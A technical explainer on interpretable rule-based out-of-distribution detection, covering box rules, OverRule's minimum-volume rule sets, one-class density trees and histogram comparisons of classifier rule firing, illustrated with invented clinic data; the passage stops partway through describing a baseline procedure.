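# Out-of-distribution detection with interpretable rules

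## The detection problem and what a rule is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model was drawn from a different probability distribution than the model's training data. Inputs drawn from the same distribution are called in-distribution. A model returns a prediction for either kind, usually with no sign of which it received. For example, a hospital's risk model trained on adults may be used on children, and a network monitor may receive traffic from an attack that did not exist when engineers recorded its training data. Most detectors reduce an input to a single number for how unusual it looks. Rule-based detectors describe the training data in conditions that a person can read, such as "age 18 to 90 and dose 4 to 40 mg", and flag inputs that break the description or fit it in an unusual way.

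### Why a classifier answers anyway

Take an invented clinic that prescribes one drug; all its patients and figures are made up. A classifier estimates the probability of a side effect from two features, age in years and daily dose in milligrams. Its training data cover a few thousand adults aged 18 to 90 on doses of 4 to 40 mg. The classifier is a logistic regression, which squeezes a weighted sum z into the range from 0 to 1:

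z = 0.15 × dose + 0.03 × age − 6, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a 60-year-old on 25 mg, a typical patient at this clinic, z is −0.45 and p is 39%. For a four-year-old on 10 mg, p is about 1%, and for a 60-year-old on 58 mg it is about 99%. The formula gives probabilities near 0 or 100% for the two patients about whom the clinic has no evidence, and one closer to 50% for the typical patient, about whom it has plenty.

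The model is working normally. Training chose three numbers so that the formula fits the adults, but the formula has a value for every age and dose, and it doesn't record which ages and doses the adults had. The probability is 50% along the line where z = 0 and moves towards 0 or 1 with distance from that line. An OOD input can easily lie far from the line and so get a probability near 0 or 1.

A classifier's own confidence can therefore be a poor indicator of whether an input is OOD. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested this on intensive-care records from two public databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. With two common types of neural network, some detectors that relied on the classifier's output did worse than random guessing on MIMIC-IV, because the networks gave higher confidence to the OOD patients. A transformer trained on the same task did not have this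 problem, so the severity of the problem depends on the architecture.

### Score, threshold and flag

An OOD detector is a second function that runs alongside the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form. The detector gives each input x a score S(x), which is larger for more unusual inputs, and flags x when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The clinic can then withhold the prediction and send the case to a doctor.

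A crude score for the clinic needs only the training ranges. Ages run from 18 to 90, so their centre is 54 and their half-width 36; doses have centre 22 and half-width 18. Let

S = the larger of |age − 54| / 36 and |dose − 22| / 18.

The score is 0 at the centre, 1 at the edge of a range and above 1 outside it. Of ten new invented patients, six come from the clinic's usual population. The other four come from another hospital, which also gives the drug to children and uses it for a second disease.

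| Patient | Source | Age | Dose (mg) | Score | Flag at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clinic | 60 | 25 | 0.17 | no |
| B | clinic | 45 | 28 | 0.33 | no |
| C | clinic | 36 | 16 | 0.50 | no |
| D | clinic | 78 | 19 | 0.67 | no |
| E | clinic | 66 | 37 | 0.83 | no |
| F | clinic | 93 | 13 | 1.08 | yes |
| G | other hospital | 40 | 31 | 0.50 | no |
| H | other hospital | 17 | 10 | 1.03 | yes |
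| I | other hospital | 4 | 10 | 1.39 | yes |
| J | other hospital | 60 | 58 | 2.00 | yes |

Patient F is a false alarm, an in-distribution input that the detector flags. Patient G is a miss, an OOD input that it accepts. The accepted region is the set of inputs that the detector does not flag. Coverage is the share of in-distribution inputs inside that region, here five of six, or 83%. Raising τ to 1.2 removes the false alarm but adds a second miss, patient H.

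Two measures summarise a detector without requiring the user to choose a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half; 50% is chance. The ten patients make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one OOD patient and one clinic patient. I and J score above all six clinic patients, H above five, and G above two with one tie, so the AUROC is 19.5/24, or 81%.

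FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, but papers differ on which class is "positive". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts while accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs. In *What Information Matters?* (2026), FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as OOD. The clinic's data has so few patients that reaching 95% means catching every positive. Under the first convention, accepting all six clinic patients also accepts outsiders G and H, for an FPR95 of 50%. Under the second, flagging all four outsiders also flags clinic patients C, D, E and F, for an FPR95 of 67%. Because the same scores give both figures, an FPR95 is hard to use unless the paper states which class is positive.

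A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still reject few OOD inputs at a practical threshold. In a synthetic test by Cai and colleagues, one detector reached an AUROC of 61.1% on inputs from unseen classes, yet accepted 91.6% of them at a threshold that kept at least 95% of the in-distribution inputs. Random scores would have accepted about 95%. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 patients are OOD. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution patients and misses half of the OOD ones will flag 10 OOD patients and 499 in-distribution patients.

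To choose τ, the clinic can set aside some in-distribution patients as a calibration set and fit the detector on the rest. If 950 of 1,000 calibration patients score at or below τ, coverage on similar future patients should be near 95%. The clinic cannot estimate the miss rate this way because it does not know which outsiders will come. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) likewise define the problem so that the learner never sees the OOD distribution in training. They show that even a guarantee that the two distributions do not overlap is not enough, in general, to make detection learnable.

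### Near and far

Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs do not. Patient J is far from the clinic's data. Patient G is as near as possible, because a 40-year-old on 31 mg could have come from the clinic. The difference lies in a disease that neither age nor dose records, so a detector that uses only those two features cannot separate G from a clinic patient with the same values.

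Azizmalayeri and colleagues used two databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. They made near OOD sets by splitting one database on a single characteristic (patients over 70 as in-distribution, the rest as OOD) and far OOD sets by pairing one database with the other. One detector they tested was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input; poor reconstruction is taken as a sign of novelty. On far inputs, its AUROC was 96.5% when trained on eICU and 99.8% when trained on MIMIC-IV. On the age split, these figures fell to 50.0% and 56.8%, so a high score on far OOD tests is weak evidence that a detector will do well on near ones.

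The meanings of "near" and "far" also vary between fields. For images, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes separating near from far by similarity of meaning. If the photographs of ImageNet-1K are in-distribution, handwritten digits (MNIST) are far and the animals and plants of iNaturalist are near. Two databases of intensive-care patients would seem near by that standard. Garov and Chaudhuri define far OOD more strictly, as a gap of more than some fixed distance between the regions that the two distributions occupy.

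We have to decide what counts as OOD before we can distinguish near from far, and no score can determine this. Cai and colleagues point out that a known class of object from a new domain is in-distribution if the aim is to catch new classes, and OOD if the aim is to catch new sources. Whether G should raise an alarm depends on whether the clinic wants its classifier used for the second disease.

### Rules, rule sets and boxes

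A rule is a conjunction of conditions on features, so an input satisfies it only if every condition holds. When a rule sets a lower and an upper limit on each numerical feature, the region it describes is a box. The clinic's detector at τ = 1 is one box, "age 18 to 90 and dose 4 to 40". A rule set joins several rules with OR, so an input satisfies the set if it satisfies at least one rule. Conditions need not be numerical, and a rule need not mention every feature. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "(age below 30 and female) or married".

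One box is seldom enough. Suppose the clinic's doctors never give more than 20 mg to anyone over 69. The box still accepts an 85-year-old on 38 mg, since each value is unremarkable alone. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, list exactly these drawbacks of the single box: it cannot identify empty regions inside the ranges, and it ignores correlation between features. Two rules do better:

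- R1: age 18 to 69 and dose 8 to 40
- R2: age 70 to 90 and dose 4 to 20

The decisions for all ten patients in the table stay the same, and the detector now flags the 85-year-old. Finding a small set of boxes that encloses most of the training data in little volume is a separate problem.

If the boxes are H₁, H₂ and so on, the detector flags x when x lies outside their union. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to catch attacks on computer networks. A neural network learns boxes around harmless traffic. For example, for a connection with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 forward packets, it produces the rule "mean packet length 430 to 610 and forward packets 9 to 22". After training, detection no longer requires the neural network. The system flags a connection that matches no rule and shows the operator which conditions of the nearest rule it violates.

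The main attraction of rules is that a reader can see from them why a case was flagged. Patient J is nearest to rule R1 but breaks its condition "dose at most 40", and F is nearest to R2 but breaks "age at most 90". The explanation always matches the detector because both are the same set of conditions. By contrast, Fu and colleagues tested separate explanation methods, which gave different results from the detector they were explaining on up to 7.17% of connections.

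The 85-year-old on 38 mg breaks one condition of R1, by 16 years of age, and one condition of R2, by 18 mg. Which rule is nearer depends on how the detector weighs years against milligrams. If each feature is divided by the width of its training range (72 years and 36 mg), the distances are 0.22 and 0.50, so R1 is nearer and the explanation is "age above 69". A doctor would surely find "dose above 20 at age 85" more useful. Both explanations correctly describe why the detector flagged the patient, but neither gives the cause of the anomaly. Patient J's flag mentions the dose but not the second disease that led to it.

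Readable rules can also be too numerous to audit. A single rule from Fu and colleagues' system takes seconds to read, but the system compiled 15,850 rules for one of their datasets, and nobody will audit them all.

### Outside every rule, or an odd pattern of rules

So far the alarm has come from an input that lies outside every rule. A rule fires when an input satisfies it, and an unusual pattern of firing can be a second signal even when every input satisfies some rule. Say that 80% of the clinic's training patients satisfy R1 and 20% satisfy R2. One week 200 patients arrive, of whom 60 satisfy R1 and 140 satisfy R2. No patient deserves a flag alone, but the group's proportions, 30% and 70%, are far from those in the training data. Judging each input alone is called single-input detection, and judging a group together is called batch detection. The second signal suits batch detection, but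 where rules overlap, a single input can also stand out by satisfying a combination of rules that few training inputs satisfied.

The second signal matters most when the rules come from a classifier, because rules that predict often lack the outer limits of rules that describe the data. The final branches ("leaves") of a decision tree, for example, divide up the whole input space, so every input lands in one. In a tree for the clinic, the four-year-old on 10 mg might fall under "age at most 50 and dose at most 22" along with hundreds of adults. *Rule-based out-of-distribution detection* (De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues, 2023) starts from if-then classification rules, and an input may satisfy several of them or none. It compares how often each rule fires in training with how often it fires in later batches. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) likewise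 judges a set of inputs by comparing their encodings under an ensemble of trees.

Checking whether an input falls outside every rule can also fail to detect OOD data in practice. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports tests in which one class was left out of training and used as the OOD data. The rules still fired on that class, and the method needed a further measure to detect it.

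### What the conditions refer to

The clinic's rules and those of Fu and colleagues use raw features, so anyone who knows the units can check them. Raw features are less helpful for images, where a condition on the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Some methods therefore write rules over concepts, which are properties with a human name, such as colour or shape, that a neural network identifies in the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) combines such a network with first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. If the network mistakes a triangle for a circle, the explanation will be wrong even though the logic is applied correctly.

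Other methods place the conditions on a network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. One of the detectors that Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared records the range of certain products of activations over the training data, then measures how far a new input's products fall outside that range. This works like the clinic's range check, but the quantities have no names, so the user learns very little from a broken condition.

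### Where the idea comes from

Learning from examples of one class alone is an old problem, which Moya and Hush named one-class classification in 1996. Early uses included monitoring helicopter gearboxes and nuclear plants, where records of normal operation are plentiful and records of disaster are scarce. Chemists came to use boxes through regulation. Models known as QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships) predict a property of a chemical, such as toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its molecule, and as Sahigara and colleagues recount, the OECD's validation principles of 2004 require each model to have "a defined domain of applicability". The simplest such domain is the box between the smallest and largest training value of each descriptor. *New public QSAR model for carcinogenicity* lists those limits in full and treats predictions outside them as less reliable. *Development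 of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, from 2026, still uses the box but adds a measure of distance from the centre of the training data, which flags some of the chemicals that a box would accept. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, a 2025 survey of models for thyroid disruption, found no universally accepted way to define the domain. It also found that 32 models, about 37% of the total, did not explicitly define one, despite the OECD principle.

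## Covering the training data with a small set of boxes

Building a box from the training minima and maxima requires no search, and the box accepts every training input, but its limits depend entirely on the most extreme cases. If the clinic had once treated a three-year-old on 10 mg, the age limits would become 3 to 90, and the detector would accept every child aged three or older on any dose from 4 to 40 mg.

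One remedy is to trim each feature separately, for instance to the middle 90% of ages and the middle 90% of doses. However, coverage falls with each feature trimmed. If the two features are independent, only 81% of patients fall within both ranges, and with ten independent features only 35% fall within all ten. Trimming also leaves empty gaps inside the box.

### The smallest region that holds most of the data

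A better approach is to fix the coverage and then ask for the smallest region that achieves it:

minimise V(C) subject to P(C) ≥ α

Here C is a region of the feature space, V(C) is its volume, and P(C) is the probability that an in-distribution input falls inside it. The solution is called a minimum-volume set. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) credits the idea to Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997).

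If C can have any shape, we can find the solution by dividing the space into tiny cells of equal size. To collect a share α of the data in as few cells as possible, we take the cells in order from fullest to emptiest and stop on reaching α. The result contains every cell above some density and none below it. A rule learner must build C from boxes, so it looks for the smallest-volume union of boxes that contains a share α of the data.

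The share α is normally set a little below 1. A bell-shaped distribution extends forever, so only the whole space would contain all of it. In real data, covering every record would let a few stray ones stretch the region, as the three-year-old did. Setting α below 1 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 1 − α on the training data.

### What accepted volume measures

Volume matters because the OOD inputs are unknown when the detector is built. If they were spread uniformly over the feature space, the share of them that the detector accepted (its miss rate) would equal the accepted region's share of the total volume. Clémençon and Thomas relate this to the ROC curve. Plotting volume against coverage for every threshold of a score gives a very similar curve, with the uniform measure in place of the distribution of anomalies.

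Real OOD inputs are rarely uniform, however, and what counts as uniform depends on how the features are recorded. For doses from 1 to 100 mg, the interval from 1 to 10 mg makes up 9% of the range in milligrams but half of it on a logarithmic scale, so the same rule can have a small or large volume. Minimising accepted volume is reasonable when nothing is known about the OOD inputs, but the volume isn't an estimate of how many of them the rules will accept.

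### OverRule's first stage

OverRule, an algorithm that Oberst and colleagues presented at AISTATS 2020, learns minimum-volume rule sets to describe where treatment groups overlap, rather than to detect OOD inputs. A study that compares two treatments can only support conclusions about kinds of patients found in both treatment groups. OverRule first learns rules for the support, the region where the study has patients. It then fits a model of each patient's probability of receiving each treatment, and learns a second set of rules for the part of the support where every treatment is reasonably likely.

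The first stage is itself an OOD detector, since an input outside the support rules is unlike the study's patients. The second stage cannot replace it because a treatment model can return a probability near 50% for a patient unlike anyone in the study, just as the clinic's classifier returned a confident answer for a four-year-old.

To learn the support, OverRule needs the volume of many candidate rule sets. The volume of one box is easy to compute, but when boxes overlap, the volume of their union is less than the sum of their volumes. OverRule therefore draws uniform random points from the feature space as background samples and measures the share that a rule set accepts. With 10,000 background samples and a true volume of 10% of the space, the standard error of this estimate is 0.3 percentage points. This turns the problem into a classification problem, in which the rule set must accept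 at least a share α of the training data and as few background samples as possible.

Many tiny boxes would do this very well and nobody could read them. OverRule therefore adds a charge of λ₀ for each rule and λ₁ for each condition:

cost = share of background samples accepted + λ₀ × (number of rules) + λ₁ × (number of conditions)

An invented example shows how the terms trade off. A second clinic has 1,000 training patients: 600 are aged 20 to 40 and take 30 to 40 mg, 380 are aged 60 to 90 and take 5 to 15 mg, and the other 20 are outliers with ages from 2 to 98 and doses from 1 to 49 mg. The feature space covers ages 0 to 100 and doses 0 to 50 mg, an area of 5,000. Let α = 0.98, λ₀ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.001, and count each lower or upper limit as one condition.

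| Region | Coverage | Accepted volume | Conditions | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box from minima to maxima | 100% | 92% | 4 | 0.014 | 0.936 |
| One box around both groups | 99% | 49% | 4 | 0.014 | 0.504 |
| Two boxes, one per group | 98% | 10% | 8 | 0.028 | 0.128 |

The single box around both groups (age 20 to 90, dose 5 to 40) contains 10 of the strays. It also accepts a 50-year-old on 20 mg, who resembles neither group and whom the two boxes flag. Using two boxes instead of one reduces coverage by one point and volume by 39 points, and adds only 0.014 to the penalty. A third box would have to remove at least another 1.4% of the feature space to justify its penalty.

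The penalty can also remove individual limits, leaving a box open on one side. Dropping a condition can only enlarge the region, so the rule set still meets the coverage requirement. The best rule set therefore keeps a condition only if that condition excludes at least λ₁ of the volume. If λ₁ were 0.05, the limit "dose at least 5" on the older group would be dropped, because it excludes only 3% of the space. The detector would then accept a 75-year-old on 1 mg.

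### Searching through the candidate rules

Finding a small set of boxes is difficult because there are so many possible rules. OverRule turns every feature into yes-or-no conditions, usually by splitting numerical features at their deciles (the values that divide the data into tenths). A rule can require a yes-or-no feature to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 22 such features allow 3²², or about 31 billion, rules.

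Oberst and colleagues first write the task as an integer program. Each candidate rule k has a switch r_k, equal to 1 if the rule is used and 0 if not. Let b_k be the share of background samples that rule k accepts and p_k its number of conditions. The program minimises

Σ r_k × (b_k + λ₀ + λ₁p_k)

while leaving at most a share 1 − α of the training points outside every chosen rule. This sum counts a background sample twice if two chosen rules accept it, so it overstates the volume of overlapping boxes. The exact count would avoid this, but the sum gave better numerical results.

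The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with a small pool of rules that have one condition each.
2. Allow the switches to take fractional values and solve the resulting linear program, which is much easier than the integer version.
3. Read off a weight μ for each training point. It measures how much the requirement to cover that point adds to the cost.
4. Look for a new rule whose own cost, b_k + λ₀ + λ₁p_k, is less than the total weight of the training points it accepts. Adding such a rule can lower the overall cost. A beam search finds candidates by keeping a limited number of promising rules and extending each by one condition.
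5. Add the new rules to the pool and return to step 2, until the search finds no improvement or reaches its limit.
6. Turn the fractions into a definite choice with a greedy algorithm that picks rules from the final pool until they cover enough of the data.

Steps 2 to 5, known as column generation, avoid listing all 31 billion rules. In the second clinic's example, the box around the younger group has a cost of 0.054 and covers 600 patients, while the large box has a cost of 0.504 and covers 990. The greedy step selects boxes by lowest cost per patient, so it takes the younger group's box first, then the older group's, and stops at 98%. On harder data, neither the beam search nor the greedy step is guaranteed to find the best rule set, so the accepted region may be larger than necessary.

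### Rare features can crowd out real gaps

Oberst and colleagues tested whether this search finds gaps they had made in the data. Their synthetic data had 10,000 points with 22 yes-or-no features. Ten features were rare (true for 1% of points) and twelve were common (true for half). They deleted every point for which two particular common features were both true, about a quarter of the data. A good description of the support should exclude points where both features are true.

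With λ₁ = 0.01 and α = 0.95, the algorithm missed the gap in every run because it excluded rare yes-or-no features instead. Excluding one such feature halves the accepted volume and loses only 1% of the data. The 5% allowance allows five of these exclusions, which reduce the volume to 1/32, or 3.1%. Excluding the real gap would then remove a quarter of that, about 0.8% of the space, which is less than the 0.02 penalty for its two conditions. The algorithm therefore leaves the gap in, even though excluding it would cause no false alarms on the training data.

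The same arithmetic explains the other settings. At α = 0.96, four rare features leave a volume of 6.25%, and excluding the gap removes 1.6 percentage points, still too little to justify the exclusion. At α = 0.97, three rare features leave 12.5%, and excluding the gap removes 3.1 points, which is enough. The algorithm recovered the gap in no run at 0.96 and in every run at 0.97 and above, so requiring more coverage gave a better description of where the data were missing. The beam search also had to keep at least as many rules as there were rare features; otherwise it never reached combinations of common ones.

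A second test used records of patients with urinary tract infections. The researchers took a sample of 5,000, removed all men with cardiac arrhythmia, and ran OverRule on 66 yes-or-no features and five numerical ones. At α = 0.98 and 0.99, the search always found the missing group as a candidate for exclusion, but the final rule set excluded it in only 62% of runs. At lower α, the number of exclusions was very sensitive to the penalty λ₁. At α = 0.96, it averaged 5 with λ₁ = 0.01 and 334 with λ₁ = 0.000001, whereas at 0.98 and above it stayed between 23 and 25 regardless of the penalty.

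Most of those exclusions matched no patient in the data (17 of 23 in one run at α = 0.99). "Not pregnant and a veteran" has an obvious reason, since 80% of the veterans were men, but "not previously treated with both doxycycline and norfloxacin" probably doesn't. In a sample of about 4,000, two unrelated features that each occur in 1% of patients would occur together in 0.4 patients on average, so finding none is unsurprising. A detector with this exclusion would flag the next patient who had taken both drugs. The rule is easy to read, but a reader needs medical knowledge to tell whether it describes a real boundary or an accident of sampling.

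A small volume can also be misleading when the features are yes-or-no. On the full set of about 65,000 patients, OverRule described the support with a single rule that excluded ten rare items, such as earlier resistance to amikacin or a previous prescription of daptomycin. The rule covered 99% of patients in the test set. Uniform background points have each item with probability one half, so the rule accepts only 1 in 1,024 of them, which makes it a very good detector by volume. But most patients from another hospital or decade would also lack those ten items, so the rule would accept them. Oberst and colleagues warn that very high accuracy against uniform samples is easy to reach and therefore not very informative.

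### Tests of the full algorithm

Most of the published results for OverRule score the overlap region that both stages produce together. They are evidence of how well short rules can imitate other models, but only indirect evidence about OOD detection. The closest thing to an OOD test is a small illustration with the Iris data, which contains measurements of three species of flower. Oberst and colleagues ran the algorithms on two species and held out the third. MaxBox, a 2016 method by Fogarty and colleagues, looks for the largest box in which both groups are reasonably likely. It has no support stage, and its box included several flowers of the held-out species. OverRule's support stage is meant to prevent this, but the comparison is presented only as a figure, with no AUROC or miss rate.

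A larger test combined data from a well-known trial of job training in the United States with records of people who were not in the trial. Only trial participants could receive the training, so being in the trial served as the true label for the overlap region. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies inside and outside the region. OverRule learned its second stage from the output of another model, so each row compares that model with OverRule's short version of it.

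| Model that supplied the labels | Its own accuracy | OverRule | Conditions in OverRule | MaxBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed box for each group | 75% | 83% | 20 | did not run |
| One-class support vector machine | 82% | 84% | 23 | 68% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90% | 89% | 40 | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 88% | 21 | 80% |

The one-class support vector machine, the black-box support estimator here, draws a flexible boundary around each group's data, and 23 readable conditions did slightly better. The 96% for logistic regression looks wrong because the error rates printed beside it, 10% false positives and 9% false negatives, imply 90.5%. That would leave OverRule only 2.5 points behind.

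MaxBox does worse in the table, but it wrongly accepted 3% to 9% of the people outside the region, compared with 15% to 25% for OverRule. Its box was too small and left out 29% to 54% of the people who belonged inside. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting people outside the region could reasonably prefer MaxBox.

The support rules for this dataset identified gaps that make sense to a reader. For example, the rules excluded people with a high income but no degree, and people whose income changed dramatically between 1974 and 1975.

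### Opioid prescriptions and the user study

In their main medical application, Oberst and colleagues studied 35,106 patients who had received opioids after surgery. They compared patients on high total doses (above the 85th percentile) with the rest, and looked for the kinds of patients found in both groups. A random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, labeled each patient as inside or outside this overlap. OverRule matched these labels with a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 77% for MaxBox. Its region covered 27% of patients, and training took ten minutes.

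With α = 0.9, the support rules mostly excluded features that were rare on their own, such as endocrine surgery (214 patients) and surgery on the mediastinum, the central part of the chest (54 patients). The researchers said that noticing this crowding-out problem here led them to run the experiments on artificial gaps. They then repeated the analysis with α = 0.98, and some of the new rules excluded combinations of features, such as men who had maternity surgery. The new rules covered 98.5% of held-out patients, so the requested coverage carried over to new data from the same source. The paper also proves a bound on how far coverage of new data can fall below the requested level.

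In a moderated discussion for the user study, two attending surgeons and a fourth-year medical student from a large US teaching hospital said what they expected the overlap region to contain before they saw any rules. All three expected surgery type to matter most. They named musculoskeletal and cardiovascular operations, and one thought maternity patients would receive only low doses. OverRule's output used all three types of surgery, while MaxBox picked out only the musculoskeletal patients. One participant expected psychiatric history to play a part, but neither method found that it did.

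The participants found the support rules intuitive. One surgeon said endocrine surgery was excluded because patients do not usually receive opioids after it. A rule that separated cardiovascular patients by urinary procedures puzzled the participants until they learned that hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures. The student then interpreted the rule's condition as a sign of more severe heart operations. The participants had more trouble with a version that described patients outside the overlap region, because it contained many double negatives.

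This evidence is encouraging but limited. Three people discussed rules that were largely sensible, and nobody measured whether they would have spotted a bad rule or judged a new patient correctly. The endocrine rule is a good reason for caution, because the algorithm left those patients out for being few in number and the surgeon supplied a clinical reason afterwards.

### Density trees and one-class trees

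A density tree gives a score as well as the yes or no that OverRule gives. In *Density Estimation Trees*, Ram and Gray split the feature space with a decision tree and assign one constant density to each leaf, choosing the splits to minimise the squared error of the estimate. A leaf's density is its share of the data divided by its volume (*Density Estimation Trees in High Energy Physics*, 2015). At the second clinic, the younger group has 60% of the patients in 4% of the space, so its density is 15 times that of a uniform spread. The ratio is 6.3 for the older group and about 0.02 for everything else. Flagging every leaf below a chosen density leaves the same two boxes unflagged, and the densities also rank the patients inside them.

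Anderlini (2016), in *Density Estimation Trees as fast non-parametric modelling tools*, describes density estimation trees as much faster but less accurate than kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. Trees with fewer leaves are easier to read. *Sparse Density Trees and Lists* therefore optimises the whole tree at once with a built-in preference for few leaves, whereas Ram and Gray grew their trees greedily. Each leaf shows its probability, density and volume, so a reader can check how unusual a case is and why.

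Itani, Lecron and Fortemps (2018), in *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation*, combine the two techniques in a tree that puts boxes around the data and leaves the rest of the space outside. At each node the algorithm does the following for every feature:

1. It estimates the density of the training data along that feature.
2. It keeps the intervals where the density exceeds a low threshold, such as 5% of the peak, and splits an interval wherever there is a deep enough valley between two peaks.
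3. It drops intervals with very few training points, for example under 2% of the total.
4. It shrinks each remaining interval to the lowest and highest training value inside it.

The tree then splits on the feature that best separates the data from imaginary uniform outliers. The number of outliers at a node equals the number of training points there, and each interval gets a share of them in proportion to its length. These outliers serve the same purpose as OverRule's background sample, but their counts are calculated instead of drawn at random. At the second clinic, both features separate the two groups, but the two dose intervals cover 40% of the dose range while the two age intervals cover 50% of the age range. Splitting on dose therefore leaves fewer imaginary outliers inside the intervals, so the tree splits on dose first.

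Itani and colleagues compared their tree with three other one-class methods on six standard datasets, once with uniform noise as the outliers and once with real examples of another class. They added outliers equal to 2% to 15% of the data, and some of these outliers ended up in the training set. They measured precision, the share of accepted inputs that belonged to the target class, and recall, which is the same as coverage.

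On the ionosphere data (radar measurements) with 15% uniform noise, the tree reached a precision of 0.98 at full recall, while the other methods stayed near 0.83. With real outliers, its precision fell to 0.91 for one class and 0.86 for the other, close to the 0.87 or so that a detector would get by accepting everything when outliers amount to 15% of the data. Across the ionosphere, diabetes and Australian credit datasets, all four methods had a precision between 0.82 and 0.92 on real outliers at this level, so none of them filtered out many. For one class of the credit data, the tree had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.83, which suggests that it accepted nearly every outlier. The paper still counts that case as a win for the tree because its summary measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and stays high for a detector that accepts everything when outliers are few.

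*Partition Trees* (Angelim and Leite, 2026) also fits piecewise-constant densities with a tree, but it models the outcome for a given input. Such a tree can show that the outcome is uncertain without showing that the input is unusual. The recent method most similar to OverRule is Fu and colleagues' detector for network attacks, which gets its boxes from a neural network instead of a search over candidate rules.

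## Comparing how often a classifier's rules fire

De Bernardi and colleagues reuse the if-then rules of a classifier, whereas OverRule and the one-class trees learn rules solely to describe the training data. Their method compares how often each rule fires in training and in later batches. It needs no examples of OOD data and assumes nothing about the shape of the features' distribution. They released it as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024.

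### Turning a batch into a histogram

The rules come from a Logic Learning Machine, a program that divides each feature into intervals, searches for combinations of intervals that separate the classes, and writes each combination as a rule. An invented example is "if speed is below 30 and delay is below 0.4, then no collision". A decision tree or a random forest could supply the rules instead.

For each rule r, the detector computes the share of the batch that satisfies it:

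h_r = (inputs in the batch that satisfy rule r) / (inputs in the batch)

De Bernardi and colleagues call the list of these shares a histogram. The shares need not add up to 100%, because an input can satisfy several rules or none.

In the first section's invented clinic, the share of patients who satisfied R1 fell from 80% in training to 30% in one week's batch of 200. For 200 patients from the usual population, this share has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so 77% would be unremarkable, but 30% is far too low to be due to chance. For 5,000 patients, the standard error is 0.6 points, so even 77% would be strong evidence of a change. With large batches, the test can therefore detect changes that are too small to affect the classifier's accuracy.

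Detection also depends on which rules the classifier has. Training on fewer features gives rules that are easier to read but more general. General rules fire on many inputs from any source, which flattens the histograms and makes OOD batches harder to detect. In the journal version, De Bernardi and colleagues leave the comparison between the full rule set and a more readable one to future work, so it is unclear how much worse detection would be with the more readable set.

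### Distances between histograms

The two simplest ways to compare histograms h and g are the l1 and l2 distances:

l1 = Σ |h_r − g_r|

l2 = √( Σ (h_r − g_r)² )

The l1 distance adds up the changes in all the rules, while l2 gives more weight to large changes in a few rules. The paper's appendix compares three histograms for a set of four rules:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.166 | 0.211 | 0.399 |
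| r₂ | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.387 |
| r₃ | 0.438 | 0.387 | 0.214 |
| r₄ | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.211 |

From A to B, the shares change by 0.045, 0.032, 0.051 and 0.025, so the l1 distance is 0.153. From A to C, the l1 distance is 0.875. The l2 distances are 0.079 and 0.438, respectively. B is much closer to A than C is by both measures.

De Bernardi and colleagues also consider mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It doesn't work well here because C contains the same values as B in reverse order. Rules that seldom fire in A also seldom fire in B, but they fire often in C. We can use either pattern to predict one histogram from the other, so A has plain mutual information with both B and C. A detector that relied on this measure could accept a batch in which the usually common rules seldom fired and the usually rare ones fired often.

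Their remedy is weighted mutual information, which De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Mutual Information for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also present in a paper of its own. It starts from the average change per rule, for a set of N rules:

α = (1/N) × Σ |h_r − g_r|

This weight multiplies every probability in the usual formula for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(h) = −Σ α P(h_r) × log(α P(h_r))

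The entropy of g and the joint entropy of h and g have the same form. The weighted mutual information is H(h) + H(g) − H(h, g). As two histograms become more alike, α approaches zero, and so does the weighted mutual information. A small value therefore indicates similar batches, whereas with plain mutual information a large value does.

The weight α is the l1 distance divided by the number of rules. In the four-rule example it is 0.038 for A and B, and 0.219 for A and C. De Bernardi and colleagues say that using several metrics adds robustness, but weighted mutual information depends so directly on l1 that it adds little independent evidence. The l1 distance is also easier to explain, since an operator can list each rule's contribution and see which rules changed most.

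### The baseline and the vote

The detector still needs to know how large a distance is normal. The version for a single new batch works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into batches and compute a histogram for each.
2. Compute the l1 distance, the l2 distance and the weighted mutual information for every pair of training batches.
3. Store the smallest and largest value of each metric. This range is the baseline.
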